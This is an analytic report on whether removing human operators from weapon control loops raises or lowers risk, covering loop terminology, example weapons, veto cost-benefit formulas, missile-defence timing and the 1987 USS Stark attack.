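# Taking human operators out of the control loop of weapon systems: does it reduce or increase risk?

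## What it means to take a person out of the control loop

A weapon system is a weapon and the equipment it needs to work, such as a launcher, sensors, computers and radio links. To use one, people or machines detect an object, identify it, decide whether to fire, fire, and observe the result, then begin again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. Since the Second World War, armed forces have automated one step after another, and for more than a decade governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued about how much of the loop machines should run when people may be killed.

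In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, because it expected them to endanger civilians. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, replied that a ban might prevent the development of weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones do. Both publications said that no such weapons had been built yet.

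*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) traces automation of the control loop to the Zaunkönig, a German torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. In SAGE, an American air-defence network of the early Cold War, operators at first ordered the defences into action, but the network could later send target updates directly to the weapons, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). The US Army fielded its Patriot air-defence missile, which has an automatic mode, in January 1984. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on such weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Researchers can therefore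 examine four decades of use when they ask whether removing people makes war more or less dangerous.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target. Scharre and Horowitz describe a typical one, in which a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The radar detects an object, and a computer identifies it as a possible target. The pilot never sees the aircraft or a picture of it. Before launching the weapon, the pilot judges whether to attack based on the computer's data, the object's altitude and speed, and whether it answers a coded radio query that friendly aircraft can answer (identification friend or foe, or IFF).

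Some missiles receive data on a specific target before launch. Others fly to a point in space and only then switch on a seeker, a sensor that homes in on anything there that matches its settings. Because nobody can call the missile back, the pilot has to choose the moment and direction of launch so that the intended aircraft is the only thing in the seeker's field of view.

People can take part at each of these steps. During detection they mostly watch, because the radar finds the targets. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years, writes that operators contribute most at identification, where they add context and outside information that the radar lacks and then apply the rules on when to fire. At the decision step, the launcher may need a person's approval to fire, or it may fire unless a person stops it.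 If the release must be timed more precisely than a person can manage, a computer releases the weapon. People may still be able to intervene after launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and a controller can send a Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile a new target by radio.

Scharre and Horowitz's list of tasks also includes tracking, cueing (drawing an operator's attention to a target), ranking targets, aiming, and setting off the warhead. Machines already do most of these in an ordinary air battle, yet few people would say that the pilot has left the loop. Who chose the specific target is a much better sign of who is in control than how many steps are automated.

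### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon fires at a target only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and fires at targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and fires at targets, and no person can supervise it or stop it in time.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains that the difference matters for safety because it determines how soon a person can correct a mistake. A machine with a human in the loop stops after each task and waits, so the person can catch an error before the next step. With a human on the loop, correction is delayed because the radio link is slow or the operator needs time to notice the problem and work out what to do. With a human out of the loop, people learn what happened afterwards, as when someone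 comes home and finds out whether the thermostat worked.

These terms describe a relation between a person and a machine, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a toaster and a land mine both run on simple switches with nobody in the loop; the mine is more dangerous only because of the task it performs.

Saying that a person is "in the loop" also means little unless the loop is specified. A British training card, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, made with the defence ministry's research laboratory Dstl, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the decision to launch, but out of it if it covers only the missile's flight to the target. In the second sense, people have been leaving the loop since the first slingshot, because no one could call back the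 stone after releasing it.

If the loop is instead defined widely enough to include planning the operation, every weapon ever built has a human in it. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that somebody always sets a weapon's parameters and somebody decides to use it in a particular place. But software is now entering this wider loop too. CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. An officer who approves every strike from a list that software has drawn up is in the loop for firing, but may have had little part in choosing the targets on it.

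A label like "in the loop" is useful only if it includes the task, such as firing, choosing targets or planning. Most writing on autonomous weapons is about the choice of specific targets, and "in", "on" and "out of the loop" refer to that choice here unless the context shows otherwise.

### Distance, decision and access

People use "removing the human" for three changes that have little to do with each other.

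Moving the operator to a distance is the most visible change. The pilot of an armed drone may sit on another continent, but still flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls such a machine a remotely operated platform, meaning that an operator who is not on board actively controls it. Distance does not always reduce the number of people needed. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that a single Predator drone needs at least 55.

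Only taking the decision to fire away from the operator makes a weapon autonomous, and the operator may still be standing beside it. Sailors aboard a warship, for example, can be a few metres from a gun that selects targets automatically.

Restricting access means making it harder for people to get at the weapon, physically or electronically. Locks, codes, tamper-proof casings and network security all do this. Requiring a code from headquarters before a crew can launch a missile tightens human control over it, and no machine takes over any decision. But a barrier that keeps intruders away from the hardware could also keep the crew from reaching a weapon that has gone wrong. Scharre and Horowitz count the crew's access as a safeguard of today's automatic defences, because the crew works next to the equipment and can disable it by hand after a software fault or a cyber attack.

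Any of these changes can happen without the others, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest. For example, we cannot determine from drone pilots' errors what happens when software picks the targets.

### Five weapons that test the terms

An armed, remotely piloted drone has no one on board, but it is the least autonomous of the five weapons here. A person controls any use of its weapons, so the human is in the loop. That classification can change during a flight. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming has cut the link to Ukrainian drones so often that some can now fly the last kilometre on their own. If the pilot has already chosen a particular vehicle, the drone then works like a homing missile. If its software were to choose a vehicle from a library of permitted targets after the link had gone, it would be an autonomous weapon for the rest of its flight.

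The American high-speed anti-radiation missile, or HARM, homes in on the emissions of enemy radars. The crew fires it at a radar they already know about, and no one supervises or controls it after that. Horowitz remarked that the radar this type of weapon targets might be on top of a school. The human would be out of the loop if the test were whether anyone can stop the missile. The Department of Defense goes by who selected the target, so it counts HARM as semi-autonomous, its term for a weapon with a human in the loop. Its definition covers "fire and forget" missiles whose crews rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the target they selected. *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (Lipton, 2023) reports that Paul Scharre has compared a homing missile to a dog that police send after one suspect.

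Some critics reply that a seeker which locks on to whatever matches its settings is selecting a target, regardless of what the pilot intended. Scharre and Horowitz answer that, by that definition, autonomous weapons have existed for about seventy years and the debate is about nothing new. This settles how to use the term, but a seeker can still lock on to the wrong emitter. Still, the person who fires a HARM has judged a particular radar to be a target, unlike in the next case.

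The Israeli Harpy also destroys radars, but it is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its sensor need not be any more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but it can stay in the air much longer. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that HARM, with a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, is airborne for about four and a half minutes. A crew that fired it without a known target would almost certainly waste it. Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to fly a search pattern and dive into any radar that meets its criteria. The person who launches Harpy knows the area and the class of target but not which radar it will hit, so the human is out of the loop and Harpy is an autonomous weapon.

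Some cases between HARM and Harpy are hard to classify. The Department of Defense still counts a weapon as semi-autonomous when its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but selecting only a model of tank is too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a borderline case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is doubtful that the commander selected those targets, and the department's wording does not settle the question.

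The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects warships against incoming missiles. When more missiles arrive than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and fires at them. The algorithm can use parameters such as speed and altitude. In this mode the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, and Horowitz (2016) classes guns of this kind under human-supervised autonomy. But Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators of such defences may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to stop the system from going on to others. The human may therefore be on the loop for the attack as a whole but in effect out of it for a single burst of fire.

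Land mines are the hardest weapons to classify. No person approves the explosion or can stop it, so the human is out of the loop. Taken literally, the usual definition of an autonomous weapon also covers mines, if reacting to a footstep counts as selecting a target. Most writers still exclude them. Scharre and Horowitz reason that a mine is simple and therefore predictable, that it cannot move, and that the people who laid it know where it is, or at least which area they mined. The Department of Defense avoids the question by excluding mines from its directive. The reasoning does not hold for the encapsulated torpedo mine, which waits in place like other sea mines but releases a torpedo that tracks a passing ship. Scharre and Horowitz consider that weapon closer to Harpy. In 2015 Russia and China had one in service, the PMK-2.

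### Where the definitions disagree

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The definition applies whether or not a person supervises the weapon, so both the Phalanx in automatic mode and Harpy are autonomous. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". The department removed the word "human" in 2023, but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, it also defined an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change. The wording may change again, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

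Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems that run without human guidance and in which no one can intervene. If a person sets the goals, monitors the machine and can step in, Hawley calls this supervisory control, a standard term among psychologists who study automation. Where the supervision is loose, he calls the system near-autonomous. Patriot's automatic mode is near-autonomous by his definition, but the Pentagon would class it as autonomous with a supervisor.

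Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" even with a human on the loop if supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent. In 2012 it held that no fully autonomous weapon existed and treated automatic defences against incoming munitions as precursors. The Department of Defense addresses a similar concern by calling a weapon "operator-supervised" only if its design lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The department still classes a weapon that fails this test as autonomous.

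People also disagree about whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how a military uses it. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet an operator makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, which suggests the Altius is autonomous, but defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do, which suggests the Altius is semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz would settle such cases by asking whether a human has decided that the weapon should engage those specific targets. They suggest the terms "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" instead, but these never caught on.

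The Pentagon's broad usage is useful for comparing risks because it separates who picks the target from whether anyone can stop the weapon, and accidents can depend on either. But the other usages are common enough that official assurances need careful reading. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013 that the United States was fielding no fully autonomous weapons, while Horowitz, describing many of the same guns and missiles, said in 2026 that it had fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

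## How to compare the risks with and without a human

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its consequence. If a weapon has a 1 in 100 chance each year of failing in a way that kills 50 people, the expected loss is 0.5 deaths a year. For Scharre, the harmful event is a weapon behaving in a way its operator did not intend, and the consequence is the damage it can do before it stops or someone corrects it.

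Taking a person out of the loop can make failures less frequent but more damaging. A machine never gets tired or frightened, so it may fail less often than a crew, but nobody is there to interrupt it when it does fail. A low error rate or one terrible accident is therefore not enough alone to show whether a weapon is safer with or without a crew.

Multiplying probability by harm can also give the same result for many small accidents as for a small chance of one huge one. Suppose that one air-defence system shoots down ten friendly pilots a year, one at a time, and another has a 1 per cent chance each year of shooting down a thousand. The expected loss is ten pilots a year in both cases, but a single accident with the second system could lose a war. Scharre similarly contrasts the friendly aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in Iraq in 2003, which did not change the course of the war, with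 a weapon that went on firing at its own side, which might have. A fair comparison should include the worst plausible outcome as well as the average.

The probability also needs a unit, because the risk depends on how many friendly aircraft a weapon encounters. Scharre imagines officials who overlook this and conclude that a weapon is safe when they learn that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 war. A 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter would mean about 300 friendly aircraft shot down over three million encounters.

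### Whose risk

A weapon can endanger the people who operate it, other troops on the same side, civilians, and, if it fires during a crisis, whole countries. A design that protects one of these groups may put another at greater risk.

One of Scharre's hypothetical weapons is a drone that hunts for radars and attacks them without human approval. It spares the aircrew who would otherwise fly into enemy air defences. But it may increase the risk to friendly radar operators, because a fault could make it attack their radar, and to civilians, because there is no pilot to consider whether a radar stands in the middle of a town. The drone can also return to base, so commanders could send it on patrol before any fighting has begun. If it then attacked a real enemy radar, it could start a war even though it had worked as designed. Commanders can't use the Harpy for such patrols, because it doesn't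 come back and launching it is already a decision to attack.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues borrow a scheme from climate science that divides risk into hazard (such as the size of the warhead), exposure (who is within reach), vulnerability (how badly those people would suffer) and response (what could limit the harm). They count civilians, combatants, and maintenance and supply staff among those exposed. They add that how much risk is tolerable depends on the community concerned, but concede that there is no agreed way to define that community for weapons used across borders.

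In practice, officials on one side decide which risks are acceptable. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that American weapon programmes follow, defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible authority will accept without further mitigation. Its foreword includes protecting the department's personnel and property and the environment among its aims, but doesn't mention civilians near a target. A weapon could therefore meet the 2012 aims by shifting danger from soldiers to civilians. The department added civilian harm to the standard only in a September 2023 revision.

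### Two ways to be wrong

A weapon can fire at something it should have left alone, such as an airliner, or fail to fire at a real threat, such as a missile. It is easy to eliminate the first error by never firing, or the second by firing at everything, but only by accepting the other error.

Adding a human check usually prevents some wrongful attacks but also blocks some lawful ones. An appendix to *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) works through the case in which a weapon fires only if the operator judges the target legitimate and the machine classifies it as legitimate too. There are eight combinations of what the object is, what the operator believes and how the machine classifies it. The weapon hits a protected object, such as an ambulance, in only one of four combinations, when both operator and machine are wrong, and it hits a lawful target in only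 one of four, when both are right. The combinations are not equally likely, so these counts are not probabilities.

Critics of autonomous weapons tend to write about the first error, while defenders tend to write about the second. Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that most proposed restrictions would probably put more lives at risk. Scharre is much more worried about accidents but agrees that the risk of not using such weapons should be counted. He notes that more than 30 countries have bought air and missile defences that, like the Phalanx, have a supervised automatic mode for large attacks.

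### Damage potential

Scharre compares weapons mainly by their damage potential, the amount of damage a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to step in. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small quadcopter with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

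Scharre imagines several anti-radar weapons with the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM flies only briefly, and the crew can decline to fire another after one bad shot. The Harpy flies for longer, so it is more likely to find a wrong target. Each Harpy can also destroy only one object, but the crew may be unable to recall others already in the air. The radar-hunting drone carries several missiles and could fire all of them at wrong targets. If a controller had to approve each target by radio, the drone's potential damage would fall to roughly that of a HARM, although the drone would still search the same area with the same faulty seeker.

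In a hypothetical example, a weapon carries 20 rounds and develops a fault that makes it fire at wrong targets 6 times a minute. In the first version, a person has to approve each shot, approves one by mistake, sees the result and halts the weapon. In the second, the weapon fires by itself, and a supervisor takes a minute to understand the fault and stop the weapon, after about 6 shots. In the third, nobody can stop the weapon, and it fires all 20 rounds in 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

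| Who can stop the weapon | Wrongful engagements, one weapon | Wrongful engagements, fifty weapons with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| A person, after the first | 1 | 50 |
| A supervisor, after a minute | 6 | 300 |
| Nobody | 20 | 1,000 |

The person in the first version stopped the accident from being repeated but did not prevent it. Scharre calls this role a fail-safe. The person only has to notice a disaster and have a way to stop it, and doesn't have to be better than the machine at recognising targets.

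The last column is what Scharre calls aggregate damage potential. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, which has a large effect on the total. The figure of 50 assumes that all the weapons fail at once. If one failed an hour before the others and its crew warned everyone else, the crews could keep the total close to 1, while fifty weapons out of contact would still reach 1,000.

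Scharre argues that people naturally protect against failures on this scale, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This is less true when crews have learned from the same manual to trust the same display instead of judging for themselves. The Defense Science Board found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software.

Damage potential measures the consequences of a failure but not its probability. In the example, when the weapon that nobody can stop fails, it does 20 times the damage of the weapon that needs approval. If it failed less than one-twentieth as often, it would cause fewer wrongful engagements in the long run. Whether machines are that much more reliable is an empirical question. Even if they are, a military that used the weapon would still face 1,000 wrongful engagements on the rare day it failed.

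### When a veto lowers expected harm

Damage potential also leaves out the threats that get through while a person hesitates. A short calculation can include both wrongful shots and missed threats. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents the closest published model, in which a weapon sorts objects into targets and non-targets and leaves the final choice to a person. The model assigns a value to each of four outcomes: a correct shot, a wrongful shot, a correct refusal and a missed target. It measures how much the person influences the outcome, but a calculation with similar inputs can show whether the person reduces harm.

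Suppose that a weapon system follows many tracks, a track being its record of one detected object. Some are hostile and the rest are harmless. The machine proposes to fire at some of them, and a person may be able to veto the shot. The calculation needs eight quantities:

- p is the share of tracks that are hostile.
- s is the share of hostile tracks at which the machine would fire.
- f is the share of harmless tracks at which the machine would fire.
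- v is the share of wrong shots that the person stops.
- w is the share of right shots that the person stops by mistake.
- d is the share of the remaining right shots that come too late because of the delay.
- CF is the cost of a wrongful shot.
- CM is the cost of a missed threat.

Without a veto, the machine fires wrongly at a fraction (1 − p)f of all tracks and misses a fraction p(1 − s). The expected harm per track is

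CF(1 − p)f + CM·p(1 − s).

With a veto, only a fraction (1 − v) of the wrong shots go ahead, so the first term shrinks to CF(1 − p)f(1 − v). The right shots now have to survive the person's mistakes and then the delay. A fraction (1 − w)(1 − d) of them do, so the veto loses a fraction 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d) of the threats that the machine would have engaged. The threats that the machine would have missed anyway are the same in both cases and cancel out. The veto therefore lowers expected harm if

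CF(1 − p)fv > CM·p·s[1 − (1 − w)(1 − d)].

The left side is the harm the person prevents by vetoing wrongful shots, and the right side is the harm from threats that get through because the person vetoed a shot.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the answer can vary. In a quiet patrol, 1 track in 1,000 is hostile and the operator has time to look carefully. In a mass missile attack, 9 tracks in 10 are hostile, and the operator is rushed, catches fewer errors and causes more delay. The machine performs equally well in both cases, and a wrongful shot is as harmful as a missed threat.

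| | Quiet patrol | Mass missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile share of tracks, p | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Machine fires at hostile tracks, s | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Machine fires at harmless tracks, f | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wrong shots stopped, v | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Right shots stopped, w | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Remaining right shots lost to delay, d | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Wrongful shots prevented per 100,000 tracks | 799 | 30 |
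| Extra threats missed per 100,000 tracks | 9 | 31,635 |

For the same weapon and software, the better choice depends on the situation. On the quiet patrol, the left side of the inequality is about 86 times the right, so the veto is well worth having. In the missile attack, the right side is about 1,000 times the left, so insisting on approval would be disastrous.

Most of the difference comes from p. With the patrol's careful operator and both kinds of error weighted equally, the veto helps as long as fewer than about 8 per cent of tracks are hostile. With the rushed operator, it stops helping at a little under 1 per cent. If a weapon is used in both settings, a rule that requires approval for every shot, or for none, will be wrong in one of them.

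The answer can also change with how bad each kind of error is. The patrol's veto would do more harm than good if a missed threat were more than 86 times as bad as a wrongful shot. That is possible for a warship with hundreds of sailors aboard if the typical wrongful shot would destroy an empty drone. In the missile attack, a wrongful shot would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as a missed missile to justify the veto. For a rocket that would land in a field, this is conceivable if the harmless track is an airliner or if the shot could set off a war between nuclear powers. Douer and Meyer point out that designers, operators and the organisation that deploys a weapon may each value the outcomes differently, and the people who live under the flight path are not among them.

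### A real base rate

The 2003 war in Iraq provides a rough check on the invented numbers. Over 30 days, the Defense Science Board counted 9 Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per engagement. One flight can produce many tracks, because many radars may detect the same aircraft many times, but hostile objects were still rarer than on the invented patrol.

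Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how often the machine would have fired at friendly aircraft on its own. If the machine engages 95 per cent of threats, it fires at 8 or 9 of the nine missiles. The patrol's careful operator would miss an average of 0.8 of these through mistakes and delay. If missing a missile and firing at a friendly aircraft are equally bad, this operator's veto is worthwhile when the machine alone would have fired at two or more friendly aircraft. The rushed operator would miss about three missiles and stop only 3 wrong shots in 10, so the machine would have to fire at 11 or more. Planners also feared that the missiles might carry chemical warheads. If missing one missile is as bad as firing at ten friendly aircraft, the threshold rises to 11 aircraft for the careful operator and 106 for the rushed one.

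Patriot units fired at two coalition aircraft and killed three crew members. Scharre says that people were in the loop both times, so these losses show the errors the crews failed to stop, not what the system would have done without them. He thinks that a Patriot no one could halt could have shot down far more friendly aircraft, because the conditions behind one of the two incidents would probably have recurred, but this can't be tested. The Board favored more human control. It believed that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

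### Where the numbers are weakest

The formula treats each track separately, but faults often repeat. A person who notices the first bad shot can prevent the rest without having recognised any wrong target in advance. In the earlier example with 20 rounds, halting the weapon after the first shot prevents 19 of 20 wrongful engagements, which is like a v of 0.95. A supervisor who needs a minute prevents 14, which is like a v of 0.7. For weapons that fire repeatedly, a formula that counts only errors caught before each shot therefore underestimates how many wrongful engagements a person can prevent.

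A more serious problem is that v depends on where the operator gets their information. If the machine misreads a radar signal and the operator sees only the machine's output, the operator has no reason to object. Suppose the careful operator catches 80 per cent of errors when they have an independent view, such as a camera image, and none when they and the machine rely on the same bad data. If 9 in 10 of the machine's wrong shots come from shared bad data, v falls from 0.8 to 0.08 and the quiet patrol's margin falls from 86 to about 9. If the machine is also ten times less likely to fire at harmless tracks, the margin drops below 1 and the veto does slightly more harm than good.

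Douer and Meyer measure a person's share in the outcome by how uncertain the decision to fire remains once the machine's classification is known. If the classification fully determines the decision, the person's share is zero. In their calculations, the share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, and close to zero when it is more than three times as good. They call simple demands for a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile".

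Even these figures assume ideal conditions: the person is rational, understands how reliable the machine is, and observes a property of the object that the machine does not, such as its appearance rather than its radar signature. However, a person with a small share in the outcome can still provide a large benefit. Someone who agrees with the machine 9,999 times in 10,000 hardly affects the statistics, but may save an airliner the one time they disagree. Douer and Meyer also find that a person who approves each shot and can abort it can have an equal share. But their model ignores time, which is the reason the earlier example gave 1, 6 and 20 wrongful engagements.

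For v to be high, the operator needs more than a second source of information. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight reduces risk only if the person can affect the system and knows enough about the risk to act on it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon whose operator can override it but has very little time to do so, and raises the question of whether that person controls it at all. ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further, claiming that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. A v of 0.8 is only an assumption until we look at experiments, later in this report, on how many errors supervisors catch.

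People also affect risk before any shot is proposed. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to consider human judgment throughout an engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. A commander who keeps an automatic gun switched off until missiles are approaching changes p in the formula, which may do more good than any veto. Restricting where the weapon may fire can also lower f.

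Outsiders can seldom replace the invented values with real ones. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot study but kept the full report classified. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, issued a classified report on a later Patriot software version in April 2018. Even insiders may not know the rates. Scharre recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. An error that large in f would be enough to reverse the result for the quiet patrol. The careful operator's veto does more good than harm only if the machine would fire at more than about 1 in 8,600 harmless tracks, and a test with a few hundred friendly aircraft could not show whether a weapon is above or below that rate.

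## The argument from speed: when a person is too slow or cannot be reached

Supporters of removing the human operator often argue from speed. Some attacks arrive faster than a person can decide, and jamming sometimes cuts the radio link the person would use to send the decision. If the decision comes late or not at all, people die or the mission fails, so supporters conclude that the machine should decide.

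Simple arithmetic confirms the first step for certain attacks. The second depends on what is lost if nobody fires, which may be a ship with its crew or one cheap drone. Even if both steps hold, the conclusion follows only if the machine makes few enough mistakes and no other remedy, such as earlier warning, would work.

### The time budget of a ship

Speed matters most for a warship under attack from a missile that skims the sea. The curve of the Earth hides the missile from the ship's radar until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can first see it is about

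4.12(√h1 + √h2),

where h1 and h2 are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. An antenna at 20 metres can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres. A missile at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second it needs 28.

The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar takes 10 seconds to confirm and identify the track, and the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away with an interceptor that flies at 600 metres a second.

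| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to the ship | 92 s | 28 s |
| Confirming and identifying the track | −10 s | −10 s |
| The missile's last 5 km | −17 s | −5 s |
| The interceptor's flight | −8 s | −8 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 57 s | about 4 s |

An officer who is at the console and expecting an attack can check a track and approve a shot in 57 seconds, but could hardly do so in 4. In the formula for the value of a veto, d, the share of right shots that come too late, is therefore close to 0 in the first column and close to 1 in the second. Requiring this officer's approval may be a useful check when 57 seconds are available, but may cause a fatal delay when there are only 4.

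A gun that fires only at the last moment gives the crew more time to switch it on. The Phalanx destroys missiles that come within about a mile, according to *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* in the Los Angeles Times. After the same 10 seconds of tracking, the crew would have 77 seconds to switch the gun on against the slower missile and 16 seconds against the faster one. But the slower missile crosses that last mile in about 5 seconds and the faster one in under 2, so nobody could approve the burst itself, and the crew would not have time for a second attempt.

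Earlier detection can also give the operator more time. Raising the antenna to 40 metres adds 25 seconds against the slower missile and 8 against the faster one. A radar aircraft can see much further than any ship, and it may spot the plane carrying the missile long before the launch. A military can therefore reduce some of the shortage of time without changing who decides.

### Several missiles at once

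A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defence can handle at once. Suppose eight of the slower missiles cross the horizon together and an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each shot. The officer finishes five approvals within the 57 seconds, and three missiles get through before anyone has decided whether to fire at them. Against eight of the faster missiles, the officer doesn't have time to approve a single shot.

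Automatic fire removes this queue but not the others. A ship has a limited number of interceptors and can guide only some of them at once, and a gun that needs 5 seconds for each missile can't deal with eight that arrive together. The officer could instead approve the defence against the whole raid with one decision, which takes about as long for eight missiles as for one. A large raid therefore rules out approving each shot separately, but it doesn't rule out approving the defence as a whole unless the missiles are also very fast.

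Large numbers of slow weapons create a different problem. Russia attacks Ukraine with swarms of Shahed drones, which are slow enough for human pilots to chase. Ukraine began using piloted interceptor drones against them in August 2025, and Varenikova (2026) reports that interceptors with AI guidance for the final approach have made dozens of strikes since that November. Larger raids do not always have a higher hit rate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* puts the share of drones that hit at 40 to 50 per cent in attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day, but at only 5 per cent in some attacks that were especially large or reached deep into the country. The attacks differed in distance as well as size, so these figures can't isolate the effect of numbers. They suggest that against slow drones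 the supply and position of interceptors matter more than the seconds an operator takes to decide.

### The USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx, which never fired. Its captain, Glenn Brindel, said there were "only a few seconds" to react after a lookout saw the first missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

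The crew had much longer than that to prepare. The findings of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the opinions blacked out, include a timeline to the minute:

- 8:58 pm: the crew detects the Mirage on radar.
- 9:03: an operator asks to send a standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, who is running the ship's combat centre, answers, "No, wait."
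- 9:05: the plane turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the combat centre notices.
- 9:07: the plane launches the first missile. The officer sees that it has turned and has someone call the captain, who can't be found.
- 9:08: the plane launches the second missile while the crew is radioing its first warnings.
- 9:09: the first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later.

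The Phalanx stayed on standby throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 8:50, and the post of weapons control officer was vacant when the attack began. A badly connected wire had sometimes made the gun fail one of its tests. Brindel hadn't formally reported the fault, because an officer had told him the gun would still work in an emergency mode and a replacement part was on order. The crew hadn't fired the gun since 22 March, and its calibration was overdue. Some of the crew wrongly believed they could practice firing it only in an approved gunnery area.

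The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* found no evidence that these faults had disabled the gun. It judged that the Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if someone had set it to automatic and turned the ship side-on to the attacker. The missiles approached near the gun's blind zone, so automatic mode alone might not have been enough.

Brindel kept the gun off automatic because he feared it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The Iraqi air force had flown 330 missions of this type in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American, and the rules treated its aircraft as friendly. A setting that treated every such approach as an attack would have been wrong far more often than right. But the crew may have had a middle option, since a source told the Los Angeles Times that crews could program the Phalanx to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket (*Stark's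 Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*).

Sharp's report blamed the ship's command. It concluded that the combat system, if used properly, could have prevented the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel conceded "deficiencies in the watch" but blamed the radars and electronics, which he wrote had not worked as advertised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The Naval Institute leaves open whether the sensors gave timely warning of the missiles, but adds that one sensor's operator had turned off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily.

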